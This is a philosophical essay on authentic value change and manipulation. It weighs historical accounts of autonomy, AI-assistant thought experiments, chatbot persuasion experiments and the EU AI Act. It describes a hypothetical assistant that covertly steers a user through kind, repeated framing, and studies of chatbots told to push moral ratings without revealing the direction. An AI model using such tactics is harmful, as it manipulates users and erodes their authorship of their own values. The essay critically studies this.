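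If we examine only their present minds, we have to treat the two women alike, yet Ann seems to govern her own life in a way that Beth no longer does. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, thinks that Christman's later test has trouble here too, because Beth's present mind determines how she would react to the truth. Christman could reply that Beth would be horrified to learn what the dean had done, whereas Ann has no such discovery to make. But the brainwashers may have made the love of work so central to Beth that she would judge even the brainwashing by it and be grateful. Christman recognises in a note to *Autonomy and Personal History* that conditioning can be "so fierce" that people still identify with a desire after they discover its source. In that case, only the clause about distorted reflection could rule out Beth's new values, and somebody would have to identify the distortion without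 relying on her opinion.

Mele looks directly at how a person acquired a value. On his account, as Weimer describes it, a value is not authentically someone's own if it bypassed their capacities for control over their mental life and they are practically unable to give it up as a result. Those capacities include rationally assessing and revising one's values. A man who could never stop caring about honesty can still count it as his own value if he came to care about it by living and thinking.

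Mele tells a similar story in the Social Trends Institute's *Manipulated Agents*, an interview about his 2019 book. George has developed admirable parental values over many years. Manny cared little about his daughter until alien scientists replaced his values overnight with ones that match George's. Each man then takes out a huge loan to send his daughter to university, and Mele thinks only George deserves moral credit for it. Manny's new values are clearly better than his old ones, so any unease about his case must come from how he got them.

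Some philosophers give less weight to a person's history. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, discusses a woman whom manipulators have made psychologically identical to the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that it is reasonable to blame her if she maliciously injures someone, because her ill will is real wherever it came from. That may well be right about blame, but it doesn't follow that she had any part in forming the values she acts on, or that the manipulators did nothing to her.

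To remain a value's author, a person also seems to need some control over whether they keep it, even if it had a good origin. Mele imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience from inside. Later she judges that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should get rid of the craving, but she can't. She was its author when she acquired it, but she now has it against her judgement.

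### Acting on an inkling

It is not obvious that Daniel was being rational when he worked his way into loving jazz, even though he looks like a model of how to acquire a value. By his old values, spending weeks on music that bored him was a waste of time, and he did not yet have the new values by which those weeks were well spent. If he had relied on expecting to be glad afterwards, he would have made the mistake that Harman found in the army recruit's reasoning.

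Callard's solution is that people can act on a grasp of a value that is still "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect". She calls their reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value the person cannot yet fully appreciate. Daniel could see that his friend heard something in the music that he missed, and perhaps he had liked a few bars. These reasons were modest, but he had them while jazz still bored him, so he didn't need a jazz lover's values to justify going to another concert.

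He could also check his progress. If he had heard nothing new after two months of honest listening, he could reasonably have concluded that jazz was not for him. The recruit expects to be glad he joined, but he can't check his decision this way, because the army will make him glad whether or not joining was a good idea.

Callard calls this process aspiration and distinguishes it from ambition. An ambitious person who studies jazz to impress an employer already understands the promotion he wants, and if he comes to love the music, that is a by-product. An aspirant studies jazz to learn its value, which he knows he doesn't yet understand well.

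Aspiration explains why it can be rational to explore a value, but it doesn't guarantee that the value is worth having. Elsa may have gone to her first cult meeting because she sensed something profound there. Other people, or a chatbot, can also cause such an inkling. A chatbot that hinted to Ruth every night at a calmer, truer life might have given her the sense of missing something that she then followed.

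### Being able to slow down or stop

Drawing on Callard's work, Ammann judges the legitimacy of a value change by how far the person determined the process themselves and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel does well on both counts, since he followed his own inkling and could have skipped any concert. Elsa may have chosen her first contacts with the cult freely, but the cult then used techniques that exploited her psychology until she could hardly steer the process at all. Finley, who watched what a recommender system supplied, falls somewhere between them.

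Finley's case also shows that "able to stop" has two meanings. Finley could have closed the app on any evening. But people don't stop a change they haven't noticed, so the criterion needs to include a fair chance of noticing it.

Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point and concedes that self-determination does not explain everything about legitimacy, which may be a matter of degree, with some unclear cases. Ammann wanted to test the criterion next on parenting and education. Another hard case is a heavy drinker who signs himself into a clinic that won't let him leave for a month. He gives up the ability to stop the treatment because he wants it to succeed, and Ammann accepts that such commitments can leave people better off. His signature could count as a way of steering the change, but the criterion would then need a rule for how long a signature may bind him.

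### Eight months with an assistant

Minh is thirty-three and works in a city far from his parents. He phones his mother every evening, sends home a quarter of his pay, and has always meant to move back when his father can no longer manage the stairs. Then he starts talking to an AI assistant most nights. Eight months later, he phones only on Sundays, has accepted a job abroad, and believes that people owe their parents affection but don't have to plan their lives around them. He is content with these changes, though his sister is furious about them.

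Minh's values may not have changed. The instructions that Sharma and colleagues gave their grading model excluded "values clarification", in which an assistant helps someone put into words a value they already held but had not examined. If Minh longed to live abroad at twenty and suppressed the wish when his father fell ill, the assistant may have helped him recognize it again. Old letters and old friends would be better evidence of this than his present memories, which he may have altered to fit what he wants now.

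If his values did change, each test calls for different facts.

| Test | What it asks about Minh | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Christman's | Would he disown his new view if he knew how he came to hold it? | The full eight months of conversations, what the developer trained the assistant to do, and evidence that he can still think critically about both |
| Mele's | Did the influence bypass his control over his own mind, and is he now unable to give up the result? | Whether he weighed reasons or absorbed a repeated message, and whether anything could still change his mind |
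| Callard's | Was he trying to understand a value that he had partly grasped? | Who first raised the subject of freedom, and what he was hoping to find out |
| Ammann's | Did he steer the change, and could he have slowed, stopped or redirected it? | When he noticed it, what the assistant did when he disagreed, and how easily he could take a break |

Suppose the record shows that Minh raised the subject himself. In the second week he told the assistant that he envied a colleague who had moved to Lisbon, and asked what people like her see in such a life. He argued with the answers, stopped using the assistant for all of August, and came back with his sister's objections. He would probably pass every test, and his sister would be disagreeing with his conclusion rather than with how he reached it.

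Now suppose that Minh only wanted help with a budget, and the assistant asked whether he resented the money he sent home. He said no. It raised the subject again on nights when he was tired, always kindly, and described an evening without a phone call as "protecting your energy". By winter he was using the phrase himself. This change does badly on Ammann's criterion, because Minh hardly steered it and may not have noticed it. He wasn't aspiring to anything either, at least at first. Yet he might read the whole record and say that the assistant had understood him before he did, and then he could still pass Christman's test. He would probably meet Mele's condition too, since nothing suggests he couldn't change his mind again. Mele's condition is suited to values implanted overnight, but it also accepts a value that someone had little part in forming, as long as he could give it up.

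*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems that behave like people, closely describes this second kind of history. It warns of "stealth influence", in which warmth, framing and gentle repetition make a course of action feel like the user's own. This requires no false statements, and users don't defend themselves because the system doesn't feel coercive to them. It also warns that a system can gradually take over work that belonged to the user. The signs are that she stops forming her own reasons, stops tolerating indecision, and stops consulting people who might disagree. Minh's sister could look for these signs without seeing any transcripts. They would not prove that the assistant caused the change, since people who are tired of family arguments also stop consulting their families.

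I would give most weight to Ammann's criterion here.

This test separates the two histories most clearly, and much of the evidence needed to apply it would be in the record. Christman's test, by contrast, depends on how Minh would react under ideal conditions, which we can't learn from any log.

### Parents, conversions and altered minds

Minh's sister wants him to return to the values he had before he used the assistant. But he absorbed his sense of duty from his parents long before he could judge it, and children don't choose their first values. If a person's values are their own only when they chose them, Minh's old values were no more his own than his new ones.

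Defenders of the historical tests can accept that the old values have no special authority. Young children lack autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so others may make decisions for them. A good upbringing gives children values and the ability to question them later. The tests therefore apply to the adult, who can look back at how his parents raised him and keep or reject what they taught. An assistant talking to a man of thirty-three doesn't have the parents' justification, because the man already has judgement that the assistant could engage.

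Values chosen in adulthood also raise doubts about authorship, because choosing a value requires other values to choose by, and those must have come from somewhere too. Galen Strawson used a regress of this kind in *Freedom and Belief* (1986) to argue that free action is impossible. If authorship meant creating one's values from nothing, he would be right that nobody manages it. But people can use their other values to examine and revise an unchosen one, and later do the same with the rest. Callard's account helps explain how this can produce new values, since a partial grasp of a value can lead someone beyond those they began with. Authorship in this sense is a matter of degree, and Daniel and Elsa still differ even though neither started from nothing.

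Sudden conversions are harder for Ammann's criterion to handle. A factory owner sees a machine crush a worker's hand, and from that afternoon he cares more about his workers' safety than about profit. He didn't see the change coming and couldn't slow it down, but few people would call it illegitimate. The best reply is that control can come afterwards. In the following months he can ask whether shock has warped his judgement, listen to people who think so, and change his mind. If he still holds the value, he has made it his own. This reply extends Ammann's criterion to the period after a change, which seems reasonable. Minh could then also become the author of a value that he did little to form.

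But a person can make a value their own afterwards only if their capacity to reflect has survived, and the influence may have altered that too. A partial answer is to test that capacity by something other than whether the person approves of the new value. We could check whether Minh can still state the case for family duty in a way his sister recognises, and whether good arguments still change his mind about other things. If he fails, there is reason to distrust his reflection, whatever it concludes. If he passes, general damage is unlikely, though a narrow, well-placed change could still escape notice. Beth would presumably pass every such check, and only a record of what the dean did could reveal what happened to her. This is a good reason for people to keep the transcripts of long relationships with an assistant.

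Ammann refuses to press the button that would make everyone peaceful, and one objection is that people will go on dying in wars. Ammann fears something much worse, which is reasonable, because people who feel entitled to rewrite everyone's values for a good cause will not all choose peace. Still, someone could accept the criterion and press the button. The criterion implies that pressing it would deprive billions of people of a part in forming their own values, but it does not settle whether ending war could justify that.

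### What two design proposals would ask of a system

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, turn the concern with authorship into requirements for AI systems that support decisions. They focus on domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself within a particular area of skill or activity. A doctor might lose it in diagnosis and keep it everywhere else. They say that not every such loss matters, and that a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be better off overall. They worry more about people losing control over their values, because a change in values is harder to detect and repair than a lost skill.

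They propose that a change of values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it. Otherwise the person can't judge whether it fits their central commitments. Their evidence that people miss such changes dates mainly from 2023. In one experiment, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI system and kept making errors that matched its bias after it was removed. In another, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant with a slant for or against it. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned toward the assistant's position. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their own view, and 30% when it contradicted their view.

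These were effects on errors and opinions, which can shift much more easily than lasting values. A newer experiment by Teng and colleagues comes closer to testing lasting values, because the effect of brief chatbot conversations on moral judgements was still present after 14 days. They also cite a study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues even after an explicit warning about the bias. So a notice on Minh's screen that the assistant may influence him would probably not be enough.

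Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", meaning design choices that interrupt people's use of a system so that they stop and reflect. An assistant might show Minh what he wrote about his parents in March next to what he wrote in October, and ask whether he had meant to change his mind. It should use his own words, since a summary could misstate what he wrote without his noticing. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, similarly wants assistants to ask open, Socratic questions and not to steer people by how they frame choices. Both ideas seem promising for the budget version of Minh's story, where the main trouble was that he never noticed. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test how well friction works.

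They also recommend that systems adapt to each user's values, so that users don't drift towards the system's. They think people from outside the West are most at risk, because ChatGPT and similar models tend to reflect American norms. Minh's parents might well agree. But a system that adapts too closely could lock Minh into the duties he had when he started using it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* suggests that rapidly updating the system's picture of the user could partly prevent this, but the system would then also adapt to any drift in Minh's values, including drift the assistant itself had caused.

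Kanwal and Tran set conditions on the whole path a person's values take. Besides the limits on inner conflict and later regret, they require bounded influence, epistemic integrity and empowerment under uncertainty.

Bounded influence limits how far a system may move someone from where they would otherwise have been. Let $\theta_t$ stand for the person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ for the system's policy, and $\pi_0$ for a baseline policy that serves as a comparison. The gap between the two paths at time $t$ is

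$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected state of the person's preferences under each policy and $d$ measures the distance between the two. The system must keep the gap below a maximum $\delta_{\max}$ at every step, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period below a budget $B$.

Suppose one could score the weight Minh gives to family duty from 0 to 100.

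| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 76 | 70 | 63 | 55 |
| Under the baseline | 80 | 79 | 78 | 77 |
| Gap | 4 | 9 | 15 | 22 |

The gaps add up to 50, so a budget of 40 would rule this policy out. But if both paths stayed level from then on, each further month would add another 22, even though the assistant was no longer changing anything. Any lasting influence would eventually exceed a fixed budget, including that of a teacher who had helped someone to love jazz, so the budget makes sense only for a set period. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum gap to control the speed of change, but as written it limits how far apart the paths are at each moment, not how quickly they separate.

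Much also depends on the baseline, which could be Minh with no assistant or Minh talking to a sensible friend, who might have moved him just as far. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor could be the right comparison in education. They accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, since a system may then need to intervene to protect the person's agency.

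Under epistemic integrity, the system should not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. The assistant could not let Minh believe that his father was managing well if the evidence suggested otherwise. This condition covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements, so an assistant could meet it and still change what Minh cares about using only true statements. Under empowerment under uncertainty, the system should keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want, or when their preferences are unstable or in conflict. While Minh was wavering, the assistant might have suggested a six-month posting abroad before a permanent move, and it should not have encouraged him to break with his family.

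Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch. They leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits, and say that the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence. They also distinguish what the AI does from how its designers arrange the interaction, so a company would be accountable for features such as how its system frames options.

Their conditions would catch some of what went wrong in the budget version of Minh's story, but none directly addresses who steered the change. Daniel and Elsa both moved from indifference to a love of jazz, so a limit on how far values can move would treat them alike. Empowerment comes closest to separating them, because the cult took away Elsa's ability to choose differently. A system that respected authorship would also have to check whether the person had noticed the change and could still turn back. The friction that Buijsman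 and colleagues propose is one way to give people the chance to do both.

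## When influence counts as manipulation

Minh's sister could make the simpler complaint that the assistant manipulated him. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it, and most people think it wrongs someone even if he ends up pleased. Her complaint would concern what the assistant and its developer did, so she could make it without knowing how Minh would react to the full record. But she would need a definition of manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Most of their proposals rely on one or more of four features: the influence is hidden, it bypasses the person's reasoning, somebody intends it, or it serves the influencer.

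### Influence that stays hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is at its core "hidden influence" that subverts another person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. Being hidden separates manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. When a salesman praises a car or a robber demands a wallet, the target knows what is going on. Someone who doesn't know they are being influenced can't agree to it or resist it.

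But people also manipulate each other openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do something. He might nag her until she gives in, or make clear that he will sulk or end the friendship if she refuses. Tonya knows what he is doing. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, counterexamples have badly weakened both the view that manipulation is hidden influence and the view that it always bypasses rationality. Hidden influence can also be harmless, as when a host dims the lights to help her guests relax.

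In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, the philosopher Ben Colburn (2015) gives a narrower account, on which a preference is authentic unless its true explanation has to be hidden from the person who has it. A preference can still be authentic if its explanation merely happens to be hidden. Elster's fox can go on despising the grapes only while it doesn't notice why it does, so on Colburn's view its adaptive preference undermines its autonomy.

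This suggests a practical test, which is to tell people what caused the change and see whether it survives. Finley might learn that the recommender chose those videos to sell advertising and keep listening to records anyway. But if Ruth came to see guilt as a symptom only because she thought the chatbot was a disinterested adviser, she might drop the idea on learning that its developers had trained it to please her.

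*Colburn on covert influences* (2011), a reply to an earlier article by Colburn, argues that he had not shown anything wrong with preferences that depend on an influence staying hidden. Suppose a shy boy comes to love singing because his grandmother secretly asked the neighbours to praise him, and he would lose heart if he found out. It is hard to believe that his love of singing is defective. Testing whether an influence had to stay hidden also lets very strong influence pass too easily. If Beth would thank her brainwashers, her new values did not depend on hiding the brainwashing from her.

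Enoch's *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* uses injustice as the test instead of secrecy. On this account, a preference is not autonomous if an injustice played the right kind of part in causing it. Beth's preference is therefore not autonomous, since the dean plainly wronged her, and the boy's grandmother is cleared. The test is less helpful for Ruth, because she and her friends would probably disagree about whether a company wrongs its users by training a chatbot on their approval.

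### Reasoning, gain and intention

The cult that drugged Elsa bypassed her reasoning, and a subliminal message would do the same. But many manipulators need their victims to reason well. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells another person about recent crashes to keep them off a plane. The crashes were real, and the listener draws a conclusion from them. The pictures that made Ted give up smoking probably worked by disgust more than by argument, but few people would call them manipulative.

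When someone gains from changing another person's mind, that is a reason to suspect manipulation, but it isn't proof. Honest teachers earn a living by changing minds. Manipulation can also happen without selfish gain, as when a daughter exaggerates her father's symptoms to frighten him into seeing a doctor for the sake of his health.

Manipulation seems to require intention, because otherwise accidental influence would count. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, imagines Alice, whose life seems dull to her after she looks at photos of her friends at parties. Her friend Brandon then happens to invite her to a concert. She says yes partly because she feels low, but Brandon doesn't know that, so he hasn't manipulated her.

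| Case | Hidden? | Bypasses reasoning? | Intended? | Serves the influencer? | Would most people call it manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving nags Tonya until she gives in | No | Partly, by wearing her down | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone mentions real crashes to keep a friend off a plane | The motive is | No | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| A daughter frightens her father into seeing a doctor | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, though many would forgive it |
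| Gruesome pictures make Ted stop smoking | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Brandon invites Alice when she feels low | No | Partly | No | Yes, he gets company | No |

Intention is the only feature that all the cases of manipulation here share. This is a problem for anyone worried about AI, because a recommender system may change what people care about without anyone intending it.

### Influence that nobody intended

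In Graff's main version of the story, Alice is on a social media site whose owners have trained an algorithm to increase the time people spend there and the number of advertisements they click. The algorithm has learnt that users like Alice tend to click on advertisements for evening events after seeing party photos, so it shows her party photos and then an advertisement for concert tickets. She buys two tickets without Brandon writing first.

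Graff considers whether the company, its staff or the algorithm intended this. Philosophers dispute whether a company can intend anything beyond what its members intend, and the company's public statements are too carefully managed to reveal much. Every engineer might truthfully deny having foreseen the effect on Alice. Saying that the algorithm intended it is at least as controversial as saying that the company did.

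Carroll and colleagues suggest starting with incentives, which engineers can study without knowing what anyone is thinking. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. Researchers can find such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's choices, the relevant facts about the world, and the reward. In Finley's case, one path runs from the videos the system recommends, through Finley's taste in music, to the hours Finley will spend watching next month. The system has an incentive to change Finley's taste if the reward includes those hours, but if the reward covers only the next click, that path no longer leads to the reward.

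Such a diagram shows what a system would gain from influencing people, but not whether it does so, since training may never have led it to discover the strategy. Carroll and colleagues therefore keep a modest notion of intent, which applies when one can understand a system as planning how its behaviour will serve its objective. One sign would be that, when circumstances change, it changes tactics in ways that preserve its influence. They concede that there is no agreed way to measure such intent. Chatbots could also learn to manipulate by imitating the human writing they train on, in which case looking only at the reward would miss the cause.

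Ammann describes a particular incentive that comes from prediction. A recommender becomes more useful to its owner as it gets better at predicting what people will choose. It can improve by learning more about them, or by making them easier to predict. Computer scientists speak of performative prediction when a prediction affects the thing it predicts. Let $\phi$ stand for the predictor's settings, $z$ for what a person does, and $\ell$ for the size of the error. An ordinary predictor has settings that minimise the average error over a fixed pattern of behaviour $D$:

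$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\,[\ell(z;\phi)]$$

If the predictor also influences people, the pattern depends on its settings:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\phi)}\,[\ell(z;\phi)]$$

Suppose a listener chooses jazz and folk equally often. A recommender system can then predict their next choice correctly only half the time. If a month of jazz recommendations leads the listener to choose jazz nine times out of ten, predicting jazz is right 90% of the time, although the system has learnt nothing more about the listener's original tastes. Ammann imagines an AI assistant that narrows someone's tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. The same process could make people's values simpler and poorer without any malice. Ammann considers such changes illegitimate because the people affected have little control over them.

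Some systems are under pressure to simplify people, but not all. A system could also profit from keeping someone's tastes constantly changing, as long as each new taste brought plenty of clicks. A system that optimizes only for the next click can't plan to simplify anyone, though it may do so by accident. Ammann accepts that the pressure comes from combining prediction with the pursuit of profit, not from prediction alone.

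Graff holds that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. This test does not require identifying a manipulator. Similarly, a landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos wrongs them whatever he intended, even if no particular tenant falls ill. People are autonomous in Graff's sense when they can act on good reasons and the reasons they act on fit their wider commitments and plans.

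The second part is what Graff means by a right to one's own reasons. Suppose Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. Wanting to go out more is a good reason to buy a concert ticket, and the site could tell her openly that this is why she is seeing the advertisement. But if it shows her these advertisements whenever she feels insecure, night after night, she will keep acting on a reason that has little to do with the life she chose. She may eventually doubt that she ever cared about French. Her values would then have changed, and explaining each advertisement would not have prevented it.

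Graff's view fits Ruth's case well, because her conversations with the chatbot came every evening at the hour when rest mattered most to her. The view favours the commitments people already have, though Graff allows that an autonomous person will revise their plans in light of new experience. Alice might discover at the concert that she loves live music and never much liked French. A designer can't tell from clicks whether a user is revising their plans or being drawn away from them. Still, a company that has built its system to find people's weak moments can't reasonably claim it knew nothing about their plans.

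### Five minutes of undisclosed persuasion

*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. On this view, only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology takes away people's autonomy. The experiments so far have tested the simpler question of whether people's opinions and judgements change.

At the University of Hong Kong, Teng and colleagues gave 53 people eight descriptions of minor wrongdoing, such as a manager who promotes an incompetent relative or a teacher who hits a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about the act itself, and the other four were about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

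In the conversations about the act, the chatbot had instructions to push a rating above 5 down and a rating below 5 up, and never to reveal the direction. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. It mostly asked questions. To make people more lenient, it brought up the pressures on the wrongdoer or the chance of putting things right. To make them stricter, it brought up lasting harm or better options that the wrongdoer had ignored. After about two weeks, 47 of the participants rated the acts again.

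| Average rating of immorality | Before the talk | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Push towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings shifted in the direction participants were pushed and stayed there, while ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed much less consistently. But the sample was small, and the participants were young people recruited at one university. The result for strictness comes from only 26 of them, because the other 21 had not rated any of the relevant acts below 5.

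A bigger difficulty is that each person's starting rating determined which way the chatbot pushed. People's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, so someone who gives an act an unusually low rating today will probably rate it higher next time, and an unusually high rating will probably fall. This is called regression to the mean, and here it would move ratings in the same direction as the chatbot's push. The steady average after neutral talks doesn't rule it out, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones can cancel out.

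Teng and colleagues address this in their supplement by splitting the ratings from neutral talks into those that began above 5 and those that began below it, then comparing each group with ratings that began on the same side and that the chatbot had pushed. Immediately after the talk, the pushed ratings had moved significantly more. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings from neutral talks fell significantly, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean, while the high ratings that had been pushed held steady. Among low ratings, changes in the neutral and pushed groups did not differ significantly over those two weeks.

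This is decent evidence of an immediate effect, but weaker evidence that the effect lasted, because the supplement never compares the total change from first rating to last with the change in matching ratings from the neutral talks. High ratings that nobody pushed may have fallen within two weeks to about where the chatbot had already brought the others, in which case the chatbot only sped up a drift that would have happened anyway. The immediate effect might also come from discussing the act at all, since people in the neutral talks spent their five minutes on pets. If the researchers had chosen the direction of the push at random for every rating, they could have separated its effect from those of drift and discussion.

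They also concluded that participants were unaware of the influence, since people found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds. They also didn't tell participants which way it had pushed them and then ask for a final rating, which would have been a good test of Colburn's idea.

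### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

A much larger experiment suggests that hidden persuasion has little effect in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was instructed to add a sentence or two when a conversation touched on a related topic such as jobs or taxes, at most once per conversation. The other participants used an unmodified version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

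The eight weeks of hints moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the hints had a small but detectable effect, roughly a tenth of the open conversation's.

The hints were weak partly because they were rare. Four in ten of the participants the chatbot was supposed to persuade never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income, even though the researchers added features to the site to encourage talk about the economy. The passages naming basic income came to about 54 words in a typical hinting conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. But more exposure didn't seem to help. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive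 remarks as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded.

So the experiment did not compare hidden and open versions of the same argument. A company that wants to stay unnoticed has to keep its hints short and infrequent, and such hints have little effect. Even so, when Velez and colleagues asked participants directly, those who had received the hints were somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend.

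The 21-point shift also calls for some caution. The researchers measured it straight after the conversation and cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how much of it lasted. It was also a shift in an opinion about a policy, not in a value. Ruth's situation was different because she raised the subject of her exhaustion herself every evening, so her chatbot never had to wait for a chance to bring it up.

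Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to protect people's values by banning hidden influence. A perfectly enforced ban would have stopped the hints but allowed the 21-point conversation, which influenced participants even though they easily saw its purpose.

### Open persuasion by a much better arguer

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that open persuasion by AI is safe just because people can argue back, since they may not do so on equal terms. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI models competed with human persuaders over text chat. The humans included members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.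 They moved people's opinions on British policy questions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more.

Eight hours of coaching against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' performance. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Without these limits, it answered within a second and averaged 294 words a message, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

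Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted success very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were almost entirely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes a similar pattern in another large study, where the arguments with the most information were the most persuasive but tended to be less accurate. Requiring accuracy would help only up to a point, because accurate claims can still mislead by what they omit, as a researcher says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

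AI also persuaded people to donate more than professional fundraisers did. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who had talked to an AI gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models also outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

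Suppose Ruth's chatbot had told her on the first evening that it thought she should leave the campaign, and had spent the year giving her true and relevant reasons. It hid nothing and didn't bypass her reasoning, and nobody made money from her decision. Most definitions would not count this as manipulation, but they leave open whether it could still corrupt her.

One might argue that a large gap in persuasive skill doesn't make influence manipulative. Martin's teacher argued far better than Martin did, and nobody holds that against the teacher. People learn mostly from those who know more than they do. A rule against being too convincing would penalise good arguments along with glib ones, and Ruth could fairly resent anyone who hid the case for leaving because it was too strong for her.

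But being convinced is good evidence for a conclusion only if better conclusions tend to be more convincing. In these experiments, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and listeners couldn't tell good claims from bad ones. Velez and colleagues also found that the open conversation moved supporters of basic income against it and opponents towards it, so it looks suspect if we ask whether the same persuasion would have worked for any conclusion. Ruth could at least check factual claims afterwards, but she can't look up how much strangers should matter to her compared with her own rest.

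So it seems that open and honest persuasion can lead someone's values astray without wronging them in the way manipulation does. Ruth lacks opposition as skilled as the AI. Martin could take his teacher's arguments to his friends, who were no worse at arguing than the teacher's other critics. The AI would give Ruth 300 words one second after she asked, while her friends would take a minute and a half to reply with 50. The natural remedy is to let her hear the case for staying from something equally skilled, and to give her time between conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, since each participant heard from one persuader at a time.

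Much of the effect of persuasion fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even a brilliant conversation is unlikely to give anyone a lasting new value on its own. But nobody has run the same experiment with nightly conversations for a year, or with one system making the same case to millions of people who might otherwise have talked each other out of it.

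### The rules in force

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate clause covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

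The article solves part of the problem of intention, because a harmful effect is enough even if nobody meant any harm. But the word "purposefully" brings some of the problem back for a recommender whose methods arose by chance in training. The article also covers harmful decisions, not values. Minh's move abroad may sadden his parents without being a significant harm in law, and being tired at eleven at night is not among the listed vulnerabilities.

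AI companies have written broader rules for their own models. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should behave. It permits influence through evidence, demonstration, sound argument, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Under the constitution, it is a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, which is close to Colburn's test. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, forbid the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by omitting relevant facts and viewpoints.

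| | What triggers the rule | Whether intention matters | Open, reasoned persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair decisions and risk significant harm | The effect is enough, but manipulative techniques must be purposeful | Generally allowed |
| Anthropic's constitution | Influence by means other than evidence, argument and relevant appeals | Mostly, since it concerns what Claude tries to do | Allowed, but Claude should offer balance and be wary of promoting its own views |
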